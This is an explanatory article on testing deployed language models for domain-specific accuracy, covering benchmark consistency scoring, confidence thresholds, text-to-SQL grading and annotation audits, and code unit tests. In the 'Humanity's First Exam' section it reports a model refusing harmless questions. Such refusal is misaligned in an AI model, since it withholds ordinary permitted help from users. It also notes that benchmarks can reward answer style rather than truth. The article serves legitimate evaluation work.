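# Testing deployed language models for truthfulness in one domain: application-specific evaluations and confidence thresholds

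## What general test suites measure and what a deployed system needs to know

An application-specific evaluation tests a language model on one organisation's work. It uses the kinds of question that staff or customers ask, runs on the organisation's data, and has a scoring rule that reflects how serious different mistakes are for the organisation. A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a written request called a prompt. Companies, hospitals and law firms use language models to query databases, write software, search case law and summarise patient records. People act on the output in all of these jobs, so the organisation needs to know how often the answers are right and when the system should decline to answer.

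Most published figures on language models settle neither point. They come from general benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models.

### How a harness suite works

A harness suite is a software package that runs many public benchmarks on a model in one standard way. A widely used one is the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It covers more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, built its Open LLM Leaderboard on it. For each test question, the package fills in a prompt template, sends the prompt to the model and passes the output to a grader. A grader is whatever decides if an output is correct, such as a few lines of code, an expert or another model. The package then averages the results into one score per benchmark, such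 as 72% correct.

Grading is the hard step. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by Biderman, Schoelkopf and other developers of the EleutherAI package, explains that a right answer can be worded in many ways. The best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Evaluators can restrict answers to a form that a simple program can check, use a model as the grader despite this problem, or pay people to read the outputs. Most public benchmarks restrict the answers, usually to multiple choice. Often, the package computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model writes nothing.

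Small differences in procedure change the scores a lot. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. One style scores the text of each answer as a continuation of the question, and the other lists the options by letter. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50.1% with the continuation style and 72.4% with the lettered options. Falcon-7B, a model of the same size, fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. When a buyer compares scores from two developers' announcements, the difference may therefore come from the prompts rather than the models.

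A harness suite removes that problem by holding the prompt, the settings and the grader fixed, so that a difference in score reflects a difference between the models. This also makes it good at catching regressions, meaning losses of performance after a change. Yan's *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* gives the example of Voiceflow, a company whose software sorts messages by what the user wants. Voiceflow's own test set for that job showed a 10% drop in performance when the company moved from one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a later one.

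### What a general score leaves out

Voiceflow's test worked because it included the task Voiceflow needed the model to do. Yan reports that most off-the-shelf evaluations "barely correlate with application-specific performance". This claim rests on a practitioner's experience rather than a dataset, but Biderman and colleagues, who build general evaluation tools, have similar doubts. They find it unclear whether multiple-choice knowledge tests provide information about how a model will perform in realistic use, since such tests resemble school exams more than what people ask a model to do.

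General test suites differ from deployed systems in their data as well as their questions. An analyst at a retailer wants a query that runs on that retailer's tables, which have undocumented abbreviations for column names. No public benchmark contains those tables. A public benchmark may also contain questions that the model saw in training, which inflates the score. The EleutherAI package reports a standard error by default, which estimates how much the score would vary with a fresh sample of the same kind of questions. The retailer's questions are of a different kind, so a narrow interval around the benchmark score doesn't show how well the model would answer them.

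An average also counts every error alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an output in the wrong format with the deletion of a production database, though both lower accuracy by the same amount. It adds that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too little when the system acts alone.

They were commenting on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, NIST lists organisations that deploy AI among the main readers and concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. In August 2026, NIST followed it with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft four-stage method for developing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

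Even if a system's 90% average accuracy on a test suite perfectly represents its accuracy in use, a user can't tell from that average whether a particular answer is right.

### How one average can hide unreliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured what a single average can hide. It used 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants that need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

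The usual score for a question is the share of tries that were right, *c*/6 if *c* of the six were. The stricter score is the probability that four tries, drawn at random from the six, are all right:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of *n*. Take a question that a model gets right five times out of six. The usual score is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four tries and only 5 of them avoid the failure, so the stricter score is 33%. Multiplying the stricter scores of the four questions in a group gives the probability that all 16 tries succeed.

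The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. Differences between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed (63.0% against 92.4%). Some of the 29.4-point gap comes from Opus refusing harmless questions, which count as failures. Counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise Opus's 16-try score to 67.4%.

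Requiring a model to succeed on all 16 tries lowers any score, so the drop should be compared with what random errors would produce. If Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give about a 70% chance of succeeding on all 16. Astra did far better than that because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Two models with the same accuracy can differ completely in how consistent their failures are. This matters because, as the Princeton University researchers observe, an operator can find a fixed set of failures and work around it, but cannot do so when the failures change from run to run.

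The percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots and kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong.

After checking that people could solve the original questions, they had 251 groups of questions, but they discarded 115 for ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers (the answers treated as correct in grading), variants that changed the task, or trouble with the automatic grader. People typically answer these questions in a minute or two. The grader was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it gives no estimate of how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

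### What truthfulness means for a deployed system

Here, an output is truthful if it is correct by a standard that the domain accepts, and someone has to apply that standard. For example, a database query is correct if it returns the requested figure, and a legal answer is correct if the cases it cites exist and support the point.

Truthfulness in this sense differs from sincerity, which is the match between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines honesty, lies and standards of truthfulness separately. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy. On their test, which separates the two, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A hospital that wants to know whether a discharge summary lists the right dose needs to measure accuracy, because a sincere mistake harms the patient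 as much as a lie.

Fluency is not a guide to correctness either. Yan estimates that a decent model produces ungrammatical or incoherent text in perhaps one output in 10,000. Wrong answers are far more common, so nearly all of them read well.

The best-known general test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Some people answer them wrongly because of common misconceptions, which a model that imitates human writing may repeat. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. This result made the test influential because larger models did better on most tasks.

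*Gaming TruthfulQA*, by TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so picking the odd one out often worked. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer, and in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* they argue that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. They add that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that the test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness.

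In the repaired version, too, the style of an answer hints at whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic statistical classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is natural, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no", but a model could still gain points from style alone. TruthfulQA remains standard in harness suites in 2026, but a high score on it is weak evidence of general truthfulness and no evidence that a model will answer correctly about a particular company's invoices.

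### Thresholds: giving up some answers to make the rest more reliable

A good test set gives an operator the error rate over all questions. The operator can lower that rate without a better model by letting the system answer only when it is likely to be right. This requires a confidence score, a number for each output that is meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. The score might come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, from the agreement among several answers to the same question, or from asking the model how sure it is. The operator then sets a threshold, and when the score falls below it, the system abstains by withholding the answer or passing the case to a person.

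Suppose a system answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. With a confidence threshold, it answers 60 and gets 57 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Withheld | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| All questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, falls from 100% to 60%. Selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, falls from 20% to 3/60, or 5%. The second row of the table shows that the system withheld 23 right answers along with 17 wrong ones. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk, and the best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a declined one.

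In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems with a "reject option", which decline to classify an input when even the most likely class is not probable enough. Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of this approach, called selective prediction, as a trade-off between risk and coverage.

A confidence score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Calibration lets a user read the score as a probability, but a threshold works only if the score also ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the system in the example gave all 100 of its answers 80% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Yan warns that if many scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6,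 misplacing the threshold by 0.05 can change the results sharply.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) show in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that a model can attempt about the right share of problems and still misjudge many of them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to decide before each mathematics problem whether to attempt it or hand it to a stronger system. They counted a problem as within the model's ability if at least one of five attempts succeeded. After training on worked explanations from a stronger model, it chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% that were within its ability. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting everything. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, reached 87.8%. Models can therefore learn to judge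 which problems they can solve, but a plausible abstention rate doesn't prove that they have learned to do so.

Errors in the grading distort all of these measurements. The Princeton University researchers found wrong reference answers in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. These errors made an agent look overconfident when it was confident and right but disagreed with the reference. When the researchers restricted the test to tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

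A claimed error rate depends on who decided which answers were right. In the example of 100 questions, if the grader had passed three wrong answers among the 57, the error rate without a threshold would rise from 20% to 23%, but the selective risk would double from 5% to 10%. A strict threshold leaves so few errors that the grader's mistakes make up a large share of them. The error rate also doesn't show what happens to the questions that the system does not answer. An analyst may write the 40 missing queries by hand in an afternoon, while a doctor on a night shift may have nobody to pass them to.

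## Spider and BIRD: deciding whether a generated database query is right

Database queries ought to be the easiest output to grade, because a computer can run them and compare the results. Many organisations keep their records in relational databases, which hold data in tables, and retrieve them with queries in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system receives a question in everyday language along with the database's schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. It returns an SQL query. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give the example "How many orders were placed in 2023?", which becomes:

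`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`

`COUNT(*)` counts rows, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition. The person who asked sees a number and can't tell by looking at it whether it is right.

Researchers compare these systems on a few public test sets. Each example has a question and a reference query presumed correct. Spider, released in 2018, has 10,181 questions on 200 databases. BIRD has 12,751 questions on 95 databases from fields such as finance, healthcare and sport, and often includes a note explaining a term in the question. Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks modelled on company data, in which a database may have more than 1,000 columns. One version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions on databases hosted on Snowflake, a cloud data service.

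Scores have climbed quickly. *Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) introduced the newest of these test sets with an agent that solved 21.3% of its tasks. By May 2026, the top system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard had reached 90.31% on the Snow version. Dave and colleagues report that the best published result on BIRD's test questions is 81.67%. The meaning of these percentages depends on how the grader decides that a query is right.

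### Exact match and execution accuracy

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give a strict definition. A generated query *q* is right if it returns the same result as the reference query *g* on every database that the schema allows:

*q*(*w*) = *g*(*w*) for every possible database *w*

No program can decide this for all pairs of queries, so every practical grader approximates it.

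Exact match compares the two queries as text. It rejects many correct queries because SQL has several ways to request the same data. For example, a query for the templates that no document uses can be written with `EXCEPT` or `NOT IN`, and both return the same list. Some rewordings are equivalent only under certain conditions. *ETM* (2024) gives the example of `count(dog_id)` and `count(*)` on a table of dogs. The first skips rows where `dog_id` is missing, so the two are guaranteed to return the same count only if the schema forbids missing values in that column.

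Spider's official grader used a looser form of exact match, which split each query into clauses and ignored their order. When Zhong and colleagues checked it on queries from 21 systems, it wrongly rejected 2.6% of them on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It also accepted wrong queries, for two reasons. It did not compare constants, so a query about 2022 could pass for one about 2023, and a bug made it ignore the conditions that link one table to another.

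Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query when the grader runs both on the test set's database. A correct rewording passes, because only the result counts. The weakness is that two queries with different meanings can return the same result on the rows that happen to be there. Take a small version of the orders table:

| order_id | customer | year |
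|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2022 |
| 2 | Ana | 2023 |
| 3 | Ben | 2023 |
| 4 | Ben | 2022 |
| 5 | Carla | 2023 |

The question is "How many customers placed an order in 2023?" The reference query counts each customer once:

`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`

A system leaves out `DISTINCT` and counts orders instead:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`

Both queries return 3 because each customer ordered exactly once in 2023, so the wrong query passes. If Carla had a second 2023 order, the reference query would still return 3, but the wrong query would return 4. Adding a 2023 order from a new customer, Dev, would not expose the error, since both queries would then return 4.

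Now suppose another system's query includes `DISTINCT` but leaves out the year condition. It also returns 3, and Carla's extra order does not expose the mistake. To expose it, the database needs a customer who ordered only in 2022.

| Database | Reference query | `COUNT(*)` | Year forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original rows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Original rows plus a 2023 order from Carla | 3 | 4 | 3 |
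| Original rows plus a 2022 order from Dev | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Sparse data makes such false passes more likely. If no row in the test database meets the reference query's conditions, the right result is empty, and *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many wrong queries return an empty result too. Execution accuracy also produces false failures when a result differs from the reference in a way the user would not care about. Someone who asks for the oldest person may be happy to get the person's age as well, but the extra column makes the results unequal.

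### Building a distilled test suite

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues proposed running both queries on several databases and passing the generated query only if the results agree on all of them. They choose these databases, which they call a distilled test suite, so that a query differing from the reference in one small detail gives a different result on at least one.

The work begins with the near-identical queries, called neighbours. Suppose that the reference query asks for people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice":

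`SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'`

A program makes each neighbour by changing one thing in the reference query. It replaces `>=` with `>`, 34 with 33, "Alice" with "Bob" or one column with another, or it drops a condition. It stops at one change because two can cancel out. For whole numbers, for example, `> 34` and `>= 35` mean the same thing. On Spider, the program produced an average of 94 neighbours per reference query.

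Next, the program generates 1,000 random databases for each schema. It fills each table before any other table that refers to it, so that every link points to an existing row. Most values are random, but the program also mixes in constants from the reference query and close variants of them, such as 34 and 35, or "Alice" and "aAlicegg". Purely random numbers would almost never fall on the boundary between 33 and 34, where the neighbours differ.

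The last step discards most of these databases. The program starts with an empty suite and goes through the random databases one by one, keeping a database only if it separates the reference query from a neighbour that no database already in the suite does. In the example, the suite must end up with people above, below and exactly at 34.

For Spider this left an average of 42 databases per reference query. Spider's original databases failed to separate 5% of the neighbours from the reference query. The random databases failed to separate less than 1%, and most of those were equivalent to the reference. Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running the reference queries on the suites took 75 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

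When Zhong and colleagues re-scored the 21 systems, execution accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher on the original databases than on the suites, and 11.0 points higher for the most complex queries. They also read 100 queries that the suites accepted and exact match rejected, and found that all were equivalent to the reference. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for such queries could still be as high as about 3%. The Spider leaderboard adopted the suites later that year.

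A suite can still pass a wrong query, because its databases test the conditions in the reference query but may not test those in the generated one. It can also fail an acceptable query. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database with one column for whether team A won and two for the scores. A query that compares the scores is as good as one that reads the first column, but a randomly generated database may list team A as losing a game in which it had the higher score, and the two queries then return different results.

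### Searching for a separating database

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which a generated query and its reference give different results, whereas Zhong and colleagues built their suites without looking at the generated queries. The tool treats every cell of a tiny database as an unknown and writes the results of both queries as formulas over the unknowns. A solver then looks for values that make the results differ. For example, given the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2` and a table with one row, it finds the row with `id` equal to 2. If one row per table is not enough, the tool tries two, and so on up to five. When it finds a database, it runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. When it finds none, the queries may still differ on larger tables.

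The researchers applied the tool to ten systems' queries that had passed BIRD's own test. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the system in first place dropped to third. One pair of queries that the tool distinguished resembles the orders example. The question is how many male patients with Behçet's disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts rows without `DISTINCT`, the generated query counts distinct patients, and both return 2 on BIRD's database. Their results would differ if one of these patients had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to measure its workload, but the question is about the number of patients, which favours the generated query.

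In another pair, the reference query should exclude two codes for a normal laboratory result, but its condition reads `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the stray `'+-'` as false, so the query excludes only the first code. All ten systems were right not to write an equivalent query.

Such cases were common. Klopfenstein and colleagues read a random sample of 50 separated queries from the leading system. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest. The system's accuracy had fallen by 13.5 points, or 207 queries, when it was also tested on the separating databases found for the other systems. If the sample is representative, only about 54 of those queries, or 3.5 points, were real errors. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference. The reference was wrong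 on 31 of these and the systems were wrong on two.

Another approach is to have a language model invent the data. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) gives a model the question and the schema but not the reference query. The model picks the relevant tables and fills them with rows. A second prompt then scores the data for consistency and variety, and data that scores too low is sent back for repair. To count as correct, a generated query must match the reference on both the original and the invented database. Under this test, accuracy on BIRD fell by 5.5 to 9.1 points across five systems. On part of Spider 2.0, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 40.0% to as low as 25.9%. However, on about 18% of the BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing from the invented data, which makes the test weak. Generated queries are also still judged against the reference query, so any mistakes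 in it can make the judgment wrong.

A model grades queries poorly if it only describes a database on which two queries would return different results, without running them. In *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), which studied databases whose queries can call AI models, this method rejected about 32% of the correct queries.

### How often experts agree with the test suites

A stricter grader finds more differences from the reference query, but a difference is not always an error. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two systems on Spider-Realistic, a 508-question variant of Spider. The experts did not know which answers the distilled suites had accepted.

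| | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong among answers the suites accepted | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Judged wrong among answers the suites rejected | 36.8% | 36.3% |

The experts were more than twice as likely to judge an answer wrong if the suites had rejected it. But they judged no more than half of the rejected answers wrong, and they faulted about one in six of the accepted ones. Using the suites instead of the original databases also changes any error rate guaranteed from these labels.

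Liu and colleagues used an AI reviewer to examine the cases where the original database accepted an answer and the suites rejected it. The reviewer found an error of meaning in 26.1% of them, close to the 26% that Klopfenstein and colleagues found by hand on BIRD. The closeness is partly luck, given the sample of 50, but real errors were a minority in both studies. Other causes included vague questions, unrealistic data and faulty reference queries. Using the experts' judgements, Liu and colleagues estimated that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query. Later work has dealt with unrealistic data by restricting the search to databases that obey rules found in the real data. For example, such a rule would exclude basketball games in which the team with the higher score loses.

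### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Even a perfect separating database cannot help when the reference query is wrong. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured how often this happens. They audited the 498 distinct examples of BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development questions, and the 121 examples of Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries. They counted an example as faulty if it had any of four kinds of error.

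| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the note gets domain knowledge wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The first four rows add up to more than the last because an example can have several errors.

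Some mistakes are coding errors. One Spider 2.0 query asks for weather near a given point but swaps the longitude and latitude. Four others specify a period by its first and last dates, but the database interprets the last date as midnight at the start of that day, so they omit almost all of that day's data.

Misreadings of the data were the most common kind of error. BIRD's database of Californian schools has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. The annotators had labelled it "unuseful", and five reference queries about schools leave it out.

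A question on the same database shows how an error in domain knowledge gets into the grading. It asks which state special schools have the most enrollees "from grades 1 through 12". The accompanying note defines this as K-12, and the reference query sorts schools by the column for K-12 enrolment. But K-12 includes kindergarten, which comes before grade 1. BIRD gives the note to the system along with the question, so a system that follows it repeats the mistake and passes, while a system that correctly leaves kindergarten out fails if this changes which school comes first. The query would be right for a school authority that chose to use "grades 1 through 12" loosely in its own reports, but the benchmark has no such authority behind it.

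The audit had three stages. First, an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 model examined each example by sending test queries to the database, and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions on the same databases, and for BIRD they added errors that experts at the company Arcwise had reported. The agent flagged 274 BIRD examples, of which the researchers confirmed 228, or 83%. The other 35 faulty examples came from the last stage. On Spider 2.0, the researchers confirmed 70 of the 79 examples the agent flagged.

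The true rates could be higher or lower. Nobody systematically checked the examples that the agent passed, so some errors probably remain uncounted. But the researchers read the agent's argument before deciding, which may have made them quicker to agree. Some of their standards are also strict. For example, they count it as an error to calculate a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, which many analysts would accept as an approximation. Liu and colleagues estimated a far lower rate for Spider-Realistic, 17.5%, but that test set is easier and their estimate covers only faulty reference queries, whereas the audit also counts ambiguous questions.

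### What the corrections did to the rankings

A faulty example doesn't always produce a wrong grade, since a flawed query may still return the right result. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 notes. In six cases they also changed the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have passed. One such query was meant to find the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix but sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". They added a lap of just over 11 minutes to expose the mistake.

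They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and the corrected examples. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected examples, and relative changes in score ranged from a 7% loss to a 31% gain. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong.

| System | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
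| MAC-SQL | | | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | | | 4 | 13 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | | |

The scores for OpenSearch-SQL come from *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter version of the audit by the same researchers. GSR's score rose by 3% in relative terms, but GSR fell nine places because other systems gained more.

Missing `DISTINCT` keywords caused much of the movement. Twelve of CHESS's answers became right when the researchers corrected only the reference query, and in five of them the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. OpenSearch-SQL made the same mistake as the annotators in four examples and received credit for it. No separating database could have caught those four, because the generated query and the reference shared the error.

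Jin and colleagues compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The systems' ranking on the 100 original examples had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, so the sample was representative. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected examples was only 0.32.

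These figures are rough because they come from only 16 systems and 100 questions. A score of 65% has a standard error of almost five points, so systems with similar scores could easily swap places. The measured correlation is 0.32, but the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Even at 0.7, the leaderboard would be a poor guide for a company choosing between systems a few places apart. Gaps in the test data mattered much less here, since leaving out the six database changes gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

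### Repairs and moving data

The audit describes Spider 2.0 as of 20 August 2025. The maintainers updated the reference queries on 29 October 2025, so the 62.8% figure doesn't apply to the current version. They also fixed the scoring software that day and recalculated the affected scores, according to the release notes in XLANG AI's *Spider 2.0*. They had revised the questions in July 2025 to resolve ambiguities. The shorter version of the audit used the unrevised questions and found errors in 80 of the 121 examples, four more than the later count. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that BIRD's maintainers have fixed some of the errors that earlier studies reported. Jin and colleagues have published corrected versions of Mini-Dev.

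Reference results can also go out of date. In *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, the company Emergence AI examined 32 of its system's answers that did not match the expected results on Spider 2.0-Snow. It attributed 20 of the mismatches to data that had changed since the maintainers recorded the results. In one case, the number of users had risen from 465 to 467. It attributed five more to differences between Snowflake and the database system the queries were first written for, three to databases that were no longer available, and only four to errors by its own system. The company has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it gives its reason for each of the 32. It also published a corrected version of the benchmark with 524 of the 547 questions.

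These problems make the score of 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow hard to interpret. If six in ten reference queries still returned wrong results, a system that answered correctly could not score that high. The repairs may have removed many of the errors, and other errors may never have affected the results. Systems may also have adapted to the benchmark's unstated conventions. In seven of the audited examples, an answer passed only if it stripped quotation marks, a requirement not stated in the questions.

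### Writing SQL tests for one's own schema

A company that tests a system on its own database faces the same problems, but it can ask the people who know the data. Real users' questions arrive without reference queries, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out, so someone has to write reference queries for a sample of the questions. The company should also save a fixed copy of the data, or correct answers will be marked wrong as the live tables change.

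Testing a query on one copy of the data is not enough, as the orders example shows. For each reference query, the team can add a few small databases designed to expose likely mistakes. These can include a repeated customer, a value exactly on a boundary, a missing value, a tie for first place, and a row that meets every condition except one. The rows should obey the company's real rules, so that a correct query doesn't fail on impossible data. The reference query should return something on at least one of these databases. A simple way to check the databases is to make variants of the reference query with one change each, as Zhong and colleagues did, and inspect any that still pass, since each is either equivalent to the reference query or a mistake the databases fail to catch.

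Formal search can supplement these databases and takes little time. Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool found a separating database in less than four seconds on average, and allowing more than three rows per table added little. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a lighter version that uses two rows per table and a 30-second limit, and runs only on queries whose results already match the reference.

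The grader also needs a rule for row order and duplicates. By default, BIRD compares results as sets, which ignores both. Suppose a customer has three invoices, for £50, £50 and £80. A query that omits one of the £50 invoices returns the same set of amounts as the correct query, so it passes, although a bill based on its results would be £50 short. For most questions, the grader should ignore order but count repeated rows. For ranking questions, order matters too, and the reference query needs a rule for ties.

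Someone has to decide which readings of an ambiguous question are acceptable before anyone writes a query. Emergence AI discusses the question of how many days passed between the first visit and first transaction of each visitor who bought something in February 2017. It counts 11 ambiguities, including the time zone and what counts as a visit. Loosening the comparison to allow for such differences can bias the evaluation, according to *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025). It is safer to write a reference query for each acceptable reading and pass an answer that matches any of them. For recurring terms such as "active customer", the company can approve one executable definition and use it in every test, as in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026). Users will still ask vague questions, so some should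 stay in the test set, with credit for a system that asks what the user meant.

A second person should also write a query for each question, working from the question alone before seeing the reference query, because people who check a finished query can easily overlook a missing `DISTINCT`. The team can then run both queries on all of the test databases and discuss any difference. When several systems agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the team should check the reference first. A reviewing agent can provide a cheap extra check. The one in the audit cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0, but it missed 23 of the 161 faulty examples that Arcwise's experts had already found, so people still need to read the queries that it passes.

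## SWE-bench: deciding whether generated code is right

A computer can run other generated code as easily as a query, but a program rarely has a single result to compare with a reference. A function has to work on every input it might receive, and a repair to a large application has to fix one fault without causing others. Programmers therefore use unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code with chosen inputs and check what it does. A test for a sorting function might supply `[3, 1, 2]` and require `[1, 2, 3]`. Researchers grade code from language models the same way, counting it as right if it passes every test.

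### HumanEval, pass@k and EvalPlus

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, an early and influential test set of this kind. It has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and describes what the function should do. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model, OpenAI's Codex, had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They chose unit tests over text comparison because wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did.

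Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each. With 100 tries it solved 70.2%, where a problem counts as solved if any try passes the tests. The measure behind both figures is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* tries is right:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of programs the model wrote for a problem and *c* is the number that passed. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model writes five programs and two pass. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five, and 3 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², uses the observed success rate of 40% and gives 64%, but its estimates are too low on average. The score for a test set is the mean over its problems.

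A high pass@100 helps a user only if there is a way to pick the right program out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues tested two ways with a further-trained version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one try, and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the program with the highest average word probability, a simple confidence score, it solved 44.5%, so the score achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

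A wrong program can also pass all seven or eight tests. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted them but then converted the list to a set, and Python does not keep sets in order. The elements happened to come out in order on HumanEval's inputs, but they do not when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

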